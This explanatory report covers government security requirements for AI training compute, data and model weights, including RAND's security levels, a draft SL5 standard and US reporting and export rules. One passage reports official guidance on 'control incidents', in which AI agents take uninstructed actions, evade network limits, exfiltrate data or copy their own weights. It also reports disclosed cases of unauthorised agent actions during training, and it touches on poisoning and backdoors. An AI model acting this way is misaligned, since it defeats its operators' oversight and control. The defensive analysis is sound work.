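# Government security requirements for AI training: compute, training data and model weights

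## What must be protected, from whom, and which agencies are responsible

Governments try to make AI developers and data centre operators protect the computers they train models on, the training data and the finished models through laws, licence conditions, contract terms and official guidance. Most of these requirements are only a few years old, and they borrow from ordinary cybersecurity law, export control and government purchasing. Some carry fines, while others are advice that a company may ignore.

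To train a model, a developer starts with a large set of more or less random numbers, runs text, code and images through them on thousands of chips, and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts its data well. Further training shapes how the model answers and acts. The final numbers are the model weights. Much of the policy concerns the weights because anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Lawmakers mostly worry about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and usually identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common threshold in American texts is 10^26 operations.

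### Four assets and three kinds of loss

US federal law defines a security incident in terms that carry over to AI fairly well. The definition appears in a footnote to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). Incidents include events that jeopardise the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of information or an information system without lawful authority. Confidentiality means that only the right people have access, integrity means that nobody has made changes without permission, and availability means that the owner can use the information or system when needed.

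AI training has four assets to which this test applies. The examples in the table are hypothetical, one for each kind of loss.

| Asset | Loss of secrecy | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An intruder copies the weight files and runs the model elsewhere | Someone alters the stored weights so that the model misbehaves when it meets a chosen phrase | Ransomware locks the only complete copy |
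| Training data | A thief takes medical records that a hospital had licensed to the developer | An outsider plants doctored web pages, and the developer's crawler collects them | An attacker deletes a cleaned data set that took a year to assemble |
| Training code and methods | An engineer takes the training recipe to a rival | A changed line of code quietly switches off a safety step | The code store goes down and training stops |
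| Computing site | A spy with access to the machines reads weights out of memory | Tampered chip software feeds false readings to the operators | Saboteurs cut the power or the cooling |

The main concern with model weights is copying. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. The developer cannot recall or correct a stolen copy, or see how it is used. Protecting against other losses can make copying more likely. Backups guard against ransomware, for example, but each one is another place from which the weights can be stolen. A rival can also imitate the model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training its own model on the first model's outputs, a method called distillation.

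Much training data comes from the public web and hardly needs secrecy, but personal records, licensed works and material that the developer paid experts to write do need it. The greater worry is data poisoning, where someone plants or alters data so that the trained model misbehaves. Because no data goes missing, the developer may not notice until the model is in use.

Training code and methods are perhaps the hardest of the four to write rules about, since employees who leave can remember a good part of the method. Official lists tend to omit them. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans guidance on incidents that involve training and testing data, models, autonomous agents, supporting infrastructure and the supply chain. That list has no separate category for training methods.

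One problem at the computing site falls outside the three-part test. A perfectly secure data centre can still rent its chips to a customer whom the government wants to keep away from them, even though nobody has stolen, altered or disabled anything. The US government treats this as a security matter and issued an export rule about it in November 2026.

Officials use the phrase "AI security" loosely. A draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity, summarised in Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that AI makes possible. Only the first concerns the assets in the table. Many orders and announcements mix all three, and headlines about a new AI security measure often concern the government's own networks.

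### The attackers

To make money, criminals can hold a developer's files to ransom, sell what they steal or run their own jobs on somebody else's chips. AI is also making them more capable. Executive Order 14409, President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary security cooperation with AI companies, also addresses AI-assisted crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs the Justice Department to prioritize such crime under three existing sections of the federal criminal code on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud.

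Insiders are people with authorised access who steal, leak or alter what they are supposed to protect. A firewall does not stop them. The usual defences are to limit what each person can access and to require a second person's approval for high-risk actions, such as copying a full set of weights.

Foreign intelligence services have more money and patience than criminals. They can combine methods, such as bribing an insider and tampering with equipment before it arrives, and then wait. General Paul Nakasone announced the NSA's AI centre in 2023. AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023) described the task of the centre's parent unit as hardening the defence industry against adversaries "led by China and Russia". The research institute RAND grades protection by the attacker it could withstand, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states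 at SL5.

Since 2026, the list has also included the AI agent itself, a model joined to software that lets it use tools and act without a person approving each step. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A control incident has an AI system as its source, while a cybersecurity incident has a system as its target, so one event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. NSA (2026) lists harms that human intruders also cause: getting round network restrictions, moving sensitive data out, and exploiting flaws to gain access.

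An agent in training resembles an insider because its operator has deliberately given it access. It is also one of the assets that need protection. The agencies tell developers to watch for channels through which an agent could copy model weights, which might be its own.

The word "uninstructed" excludes cases where an outsider hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them. The agencies count such an action as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat the actions of a model with a planted backdoor the same way. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The agencies' distinction seems sensible for assigning blame, but it makes little difference to the company whose network the agent has entered, and the defences have to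 work in either case. The same executive counts roughly 30 unauthorised agent actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. He puts the true number above 80, but that is his own tally, and his company sells security.

### Five ways to impose security

Governments have five legal means of getting developers to protect these assets. How strictly each one binds developers often does not match how long it stays in force.

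A duty to report requires a developer to tell the government what protection it has, but does not by itself require it to have any. A company with poor security can comply by describing that security accurately. The agency that collects the reports enforces the duty, with whatever penalties the underlying statute allows. If the duty rests on a president's order, the next president can revoke it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, contained such a duty, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

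An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or, for technology, to release it to a foreign national at home. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences. It can attach conditions, such as how a foreign data centre must guard the chips it buys. It can also refuse a licence, seek penalties for violations, or put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to it. These powers depend on an export, so a company that trains at home, on chips it bought at home, with no foreign nationals on staff, doesn't need a licence.

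Export rules can also lose their force suddenly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put a control on advanced model weights and set security conditions for approved foreign data centres. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, pending a formal rescission. The rescission came only in November 2026, so the rule remained on the books, unenforced, for a year and a half.

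BIS rescinded it in the same document that restricted remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule means an operator abroad may need authorisation for chips it already has if it starts selling enough of their computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China. BIS's authority to restrict remote access is open to argument, and the rule could be overturned on those grounds without a change of government. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and that it had lobbied Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

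Through a contract or lease, the government can offer a developer money or land in exchange for accepting security terms. The agency that signed can enforce those terms by withholding payment, ending the agreement or suing. It cannot use them to bind companies that want nothing from the government. A new administration cannot simply rewrite a signed contract, but it can leave the terms out of the next one. Federal contracts also commonly allow the government to terminate for its own convenience.

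A statutory duty comes from a legislature and binds everyone it describes, whether or not they export anything or want a contract. A regulator, public prosecutor or court enforces it, usually through fines. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires cybersecurity protection for the most capable general-purpose models. Such a duty is the hardest to undo, because a new government needs the votes to amend or repeal it, though a regulator can still enforce it weakly. It is also the hardest to obtain. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service cited a bill in Congress that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft that covered security testing.

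Agencies also issue voluntary guidance, and companies make voluntary commitments. An agency can withdraw its guidance at any time, and a company can decline to follow it. Executive Order 14409 is in this category. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme has gaps if major developers stay out.

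Still, companies may face pressure to follow voluntary guidance. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects the October 2026 practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If she is right, a court could hold a developer to guidance that no agency could have enforced, perhaps after the agency had dropped it. No judgment yet supports her prediction. The government can also take more forceful measures. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and asks how such steps affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

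### The responsible bodies and their new names

Anyone looking up the American agencies now needs both old and new names, because President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, exempts statutes and does not require agencies to alter existing regulations or contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that Marine Corps guidance on the order treats SI as covering the same technologies as the legal definition of AI and leaves security rules unchanged.

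NIST's AI centre has been renamed twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a turn away from "safety". By 16 October 2026 the centre was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it still used that name on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft. The NSA's AI Security Center, founded in September 2023, is now the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its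 programmes continue unchanged.

| Body | Role in AI security | Power over a private developer |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Licenses exports of AI chips and related technology | Yes, where an export or a controlled chip is involved |
| NIST and CAISI (now CAISSI) | Write guidance; test models by agreement with developers | None |
| NSA's AI Security Center (now SISC) | Advises industry on threats and protection | None |
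| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issues binding directives to civilian federal agencies; advises everyone else | Advice only on AI security |
| Committee on National Security Systems | Sets security policy for the government's military, intelligence and classified systems | Only through work on those systems |
| Energy Department | Works with industry on data centre security; controls federal sites | Through leases and contracts |
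| Defense Department (also "Department of War") | Secures its own systems; works with industry on data centre security | Through contracts |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Buys for civilian agencies and manages federal property | Through contracts |
| **Abroad** | | |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | Yes; the European Commission can fine |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Makes AI policy and prepares legislation | Needs an Act of Parliament |
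| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Gives technical advice | None |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates online and generative AI services | Yes |
| China's standards committee TC260 | Drafts cybersecurity and AI security standards | Indirect, where regulators apply its standards |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Tests models and advises government | None |

Of the American agencies, only BIS can impose security requirements on a developer without its agreement, and only when an export is involved. The others advise developers or negotiate with them. In NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum and the instruction most directly concerned with data centres, President Trump told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to work with industry to improve the security of data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional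 Research Service lists information sharing, joint testing and technical support as examples of what this could involve. CAISI's work with developers is also voluntary. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, under agreements that included earlier ones renegotiated to suit the current administration.

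Formal roles also don't always show who makes the decisions. The Treasury leads the creation of a clearinghouse for AI-related software vulnerabilities under Executive Order 14409, although AI security is not an obvious part of its work. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to WilmerHale.

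## What counts as adequate security

A law that requires a developer to protect its model weights also has to define how much protection is enough. It can state a goal, specify the kind of attacker the developer must withstand, or list specific security controls, such as two-person approval for access. An inspector can check quite different things under each approach.

The EU's AI Act sets the goal of an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models. Wording like this doesn't go out of date, and each company can meet it in the way that suits its systems. But it gives inspectors nothing to compare a data centre with, so they can establish at most whether the company assessed its risks and followed its own plan. After a theft, a court can consider whether the protection was adequate, but that is too late to protect the weights.

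A security goal is more definite when it specifies the attackers to be stopped, as companies do under the EU's Code of Practice. An inspector can then hire a team to try to break in as a criminal gang would, with a fixed budget and a deadline. If the team gets in, the company has not met the goal. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the company has met it, because another team might have got in, and nobody can hire a team that can convincingly imitate a foreign intelligence service.

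A list of required controls is the easiest standard to inspect. An inspector can check, for example, whether the system requires a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights. But a company can meet every requirement and still be insecure if the list omits a route that a thief might use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that companies that define their own security needs can reach wildly different ideas of what is enough, while a fixed list can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. RAND considers it reasonable for companies to set their own standards if only their own money is at stake, but not if the public shares the loss. Its own scheme combines the two more definite approaches: it defines five security levels by attacker and lists measures for each.

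### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 current staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It first sorted attackers into five classes by their skills and resources, then listed 38 routes they could use to reach the weights, grouped into nine categories. Some routes are ordinary, such as unpatched software, a stolen password or a forgotten second copy on a less secure machine. Others take much more effort, such as getting a spy hired at the company, tampering with equipment before delivery, or reading the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. RAND found evidence that most of the routes had been used successfully against real systems.

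The experts scored how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. RAND assigned the defence against each route to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight routes are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones, so a company that prepares only for criminals can ignore those routes.

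The attackers behind the levels appear below, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprint them.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
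| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one employee with access | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on a standard operation | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

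RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attacker, or at least most of that attacker's operations. It defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

RAND first counts insiders as attackers at SL3, even though it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. To reach SL3, a company keeps the weights in a central store on dedicated machines and lets staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and the company runs an insider-threat programme and pays an elite outside team to attack it. It also needs two independent layers of security, in case one fails.

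At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so the company uses specialised hardware for every outside connection to the weights and to limit how fast data can leave where they are stored. It also uses confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip shields data in use even from whoever controls the rest of the machine. The company needs four independent layers of security, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and checks on investors and others with influence over it. RAND expects these measures to make work much less convenient and productive.

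SL5 raises the number of layers to eight. Except in production use, the weights stay on an isolated network, and everyone who enters the room is supervised. Software and hardware come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details at SL3. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were larger. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. A government that writes SL3 into a rule therefore has fairly solid expert backing, but one that requires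 SL4 or SL5 would be taking a position on which experts are divided. In either case, the government would have to write its own test for compliance, because RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The 2024 levels also cover only the theft of weights, one of the twelve losses in the table of assets and losses above. RAND left out data poisoning, sabotage and the theft of training methods. Drawing on 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways that training methods could be stolen. Many involve people talking, and limits on outgoing data can't prevent this, since an important idea can be short enough to overhear at a party. The main defence they propose is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the higher levels, this includes limits on researchers' travel and communication, which makes it more disruptive than protecting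 a file of weights. A company might therefore reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

### The catalogues that rules borrow

Most American government security lists start from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of controls for information systems of any kind. Many of the controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in. The control on dual authorisation, for example, requires two people to approve certain commands, but the organisation decides which commands. An overlay, in NIST's terminology, fills in the blanks and adds guidance for a particular use.

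FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves commercial cloud services, selects controls from this catalogue. Its strictest selection for unclassified data is FedRAMP High, which the security annex of the AI Diffusion Rule used. FedRAMP High is practical because large cloud companies already know it and auditors already test for it. In RAND's scheme, compliance with FedRAMP High is one of dozens of items at SL4, so a data centre that has passed the audit may still be well short of that level. RAND also includes NIST SP 800-171, the rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, as one item at SL3.

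None of these catalogues was designed around model weights. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of AI overlays for SP 800-53, including one for AI developers, and then began circulating drafts for comment. Such an overlay would give agencies a common text to copy into contracts and licences, but it is only guidance until they do so.

The United Kingdom took a broader approach in its 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the European standards body ETSI then turned into a standard. The voluntary code sets a baseline for AI systems in general. Developers and operators who follow it keep track of their assets, secure their suppliers and document their data and models, from design until they retire the system. It doesn't set different levels of protection for different kinds of attacker. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool could use it to question the seller, but a frontier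 developer would not learn from it how to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have gone furthest in turning RAND's top security level, SL5, into controls an auditor could check. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The standard is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026), and no government has issued it. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

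The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. It reprints NIST's wording for each control, fills in some of the blanks and adds its own guidance. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. A later version is supposed to add the rest, building on the Pentagon's rules for cloud services that hold classified information. The draft's aims are wider than RAND's because they include protecting training methods and guarding against sabotage as well as theft.

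The central idea is a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of an already isolated network. Anything that needs direct access to the weights, including training, happens inside it. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write and try out code on the spot. Researchers, and AI systems that run experiments, work in the surrounding network under looser rules. The draft also requires:

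- buildings that follow an adapted version of the intelligence agencies' standards for secure rooms, with shielding against stray signals
- two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic
- two people with the highest company clearance present whenever anyone is in a protected area
- a separate holding area for all outside data until it has passed screening for poisoned content and other attacks

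Several of these requirements depend on things that don't yet exist or don't work well enough. The draft calls for AI chips that can deny the host computer access to their memory and resist physical tampering. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the host's processor, and commercial chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. Adding these protections takes years because chip makers have to design them in before production. Screening for poisoned data is even weaker. The draft requires it but acknowledges that the best available methods do not stop sophisticated attackers.

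Staff vetting is another weak point. A company can ask employees to fill in a form modelled on the government's background questionnaire, but it may use only sources legally open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state that plants or recruits insiders, and suggest that the government may have to help. They also let the company's own security chief certify its buildings, though they list the value of self-certification as an open question. Self-certification seems to be the first thing a regulator should change.

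A public programme might supply some of the missing pieces. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort on hardware, software, staff and buildings, which would give the government and industry the option of SL5 if it became strategically important.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic than its 2024 report. It describes an SL5 data centre that someone could build now with proven technology, including links that physically carry data in only one direction. The design is for inference (running a finished model), which is easier to secure than training because the software stays fixed, connections are few and hardly anyone may enter. A developer whose researchers change code every day can't simply move into such a building. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the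 restrictions rule out many other uses. The claim still needs a working example, and RAND calls for detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

### One control worked through

SP 800-53 includes a control under which an organisation must prevent exfiltration (the removal of data without permission) and test its defences at intervals it chooses. An inspector could ask for the test records but would have trouble judging whether the prevention was good enough.

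The SL5 draft adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit has to be in hardware, so that an intruder who controls all the software still can't raise it. The trillion-weight model mentioned earlier takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

| Outgoing speed | Time to send 2 terabytes |
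|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days |
| 0.5 megabits per second | 32 million seconds, or about one year |

At the highest of these speeds, a thief who starts at midnight finishes before most of the staff arrive. A limit of 10 megabits per second gives the company more than two weeks to notice the traffic and cut the connection, but without monitoring it only delays the theft.

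The real margin may be smaller. A thief willing to accept a somewhat worse model can compress the weights from two bytes each to half a byte and copy them out in 4.6 days at 10 megabits per second. If two sites hold the same model, the thief can take half from each. An employee who carries out a drive avoids the limit, so the company also has to search people and control portable devices. The limit also doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers.

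A tight limit also restricts legitimate traffic. Ten megabits per second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens (word fragments) of plain text per second, at about four bytes per token. That would probably satisfy a research group, but perhaps not a public service with hundreds of millions of users, and images and video need far more. A limit low enough to make the theft take a year would allow about 16,000 tokens per second. Such differences may explain what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its experts in 2024. Some considered output limits an extremely useful defence with little effect on normal work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

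Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs to send. A developer that trains one model across several sites has a harder problem because the sites have to exchange very large updates. Under the draft, anything above the limit must travel on encrypted drives, which the draft says may make such training infeasible.

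The draft gives no figure for the limit on connection speed. Each company is to calculate its own from the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and the draft lists the right thresholds as an open question. An inspector who measured the speed would therefore have no agreed number to compare it with.

### What developers have reached

There is little public evidence about developers' security, and most of it comes from the companies or from people who work with them. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the SL5 draft's lead author says weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expects this to become less common. RAND's list for SL2, the second of its five security levels, requires a company to keep weights only on servers. A developer with weights on laptops misses SL2 on that point, however good its other defences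 are.

The RAND reports are a little more encouraging. In the 2024 report, many of the experts understood that organisations had already taken many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already" be taking the lower-level measures for training methods. These are informed opinions, some from company employees, but neither report involved an inspection. The levels are also cumulative, and a company that has taken only most of the SL2 measures has not reached SL2. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

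Companies' own statements reveal more about their aims. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for a new model and said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth. It also said that the standard it was applying did not cover the most sophisticated attackers, such as states that target the company specifically. That sounds roughly like SL3, but Anthropic uses its own scale, and outsiders can't check the controls from an announcement. Independent gradings such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index have a similar weakness. They rely largely on published policies and companies' answers to questions, so a company may earn a good grade for its written policies rather than its actual security.

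There is better evidence that nobody has reached SL5 for training. The SL5 Task Force, whose contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, puts that goal two or three years away, and its draft depends on chip features that are not yet on sale. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what the field most needs. Confidential computing for AI came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

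Methods for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh on the same list. They would let a regulator replace estimates with measurements. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendation. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The need for these methods is clear even without the ranking, because an agency that wanted to require SL3 now would have no agreed way to tell whether a developer had reached it.

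## The duty to report security measures to the government

Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created the first federal duty aimed at developers' security. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring developers to describe their security measures, but it did not set a minimum level of protection.

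Section 4.2 of the order applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting these abilities.

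Companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected the integrity of the training process against "sophisticated threats"
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, but not how they guarded it. A cloud company that trained no models of its own could therefore comply without reporting its security measures.

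The order's wording on model weights was broad enough to cover theft, tampering and destruction. For training, the order mentioned only integrity, which would cover data poisoning and sabotaged code but probably not the theft of a data set or training method.

### Why a defence supply law applied

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. Section 705 allows the president to demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including to study whether industry can meet defence needs. The president delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department passed it on to BIS. The bureau normally uses it to survey industries about matters such as employment, production and supply chains.

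BIS therefore had to explain how protecting model weights relates to defence supply, and it did so in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Military equipment manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, sensors and security software, and BIS expected them to need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. The government can't rely on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate, so it needs to know how developers protect their models.

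That argument works well for tampering but less well for theft, because a stolen model leaves the original as useful to the Pentagon as before. For theft, BIS argued that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries who use such models, and that the government needed to know whether safeguards against theft were adequate. This stretches the idea of an industrial survey further, though the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security.

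The choice of law also limited what BIS could demand. Section 705 grants the power to obtain information, and BIS did not claim that it could use that power to make companies improve their security.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS began collecting information before it had written a rule. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* links the survey to a White House statement from the same month that the department was already compelling developers to report.

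The Defense Production Act forbids publication of the answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm the national defence. In its later proposal, BIS did not say how many companies had replied or what security measures they had described. The government may therefore have better evidence about developers' security in early 2024 than the public has, but that evidence would consist of the companies' own accounts.

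### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. BIS proposed a permanent system on 9 September 2024. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes the system as mandatory for the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers.

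The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. Unlike an export licence requirement, it would have applied even when nothing was sent abroad. A company with a reportable training run or cluster would first have emailed BIS a short notice, then given details of its security in its answers to BIS's questions.

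| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of reportable activities, including those planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after BIS points it out |
| Answer requests for clarification | 7 days, unless BIS grants more time |
| Confirm that there is nothing new to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after the last reportable activity |

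BIS's questions had to cover the same subjects as the order, but could also go beyond them. For example, the bureau could have asked a cloud company how it guarded its buildings, or a developer how it kept its training methods secret.

The proposed section set no penalty of its own, so any punishment for a late or false answer would have had to come from the Defense Production Act or BIS's existing survey regulations. The section also did not provide for inspections, although the Act allows them. BIS would have checked whether answers were complete, but it set out no procedure for checking whether they were true.

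The reports would also have been worth stealing, because together they would have shown a foreign intelligence service where the largest American clusters were and how each developer guarded its weights. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

### What the thresholds meant in practice

Executive Order 14110 set temporary thresholds for models and clusters, which BIS then adjusted in its proposal.

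| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing power of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Network speed within the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
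| Location of the cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |

The proposal dropped the order's single-site condition, under which a company could have avoided reporting a cluster by splitting it between two neighbouring buildings. It instead counted machines together as long as a chain of fast enough connections joined them.

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training at the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. The cluster threshold was therefore about 100,000 chips:

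10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they average 40% of their theoretical speed, a cluster of this size performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It then reaches the model threshold in about 29 days:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds

Smaller clusters can reach it too, given more time.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation | Would the owner have to report the cluster? |
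|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | About 14 days | Yes |
| 100,000 | About 29 days | Borderline |
| 25,000 | About 116 days | No |
| 10,000 | About 289 days | No |

A developer with 25,000 chips could therefore train a reportable model in about four months on a cluster that nobody had to report. BIS would still have learned about the training run and could have asked where it took place.

The chip count also depends on the type of arithmetic. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would lower the cluster threshold to about 50,000 chips. Neither the order nor the proposal specified which type of arithmetic to use for the count. BIS said companies should ignore sparsity, a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping some calculations.

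A more serious weakness is that the number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Under the proposal, developers had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, even if the model had no dangerous abilities. They didn't have to report a model that matched the abilities of one above the threshold but took less computation to train, perhaps because they used distillation. In September 2024, BIS wrote that the threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. BIS was preparing for the next generation of models, and the order told the department to update the thresholds regularly.

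### What the commenters wanted changed

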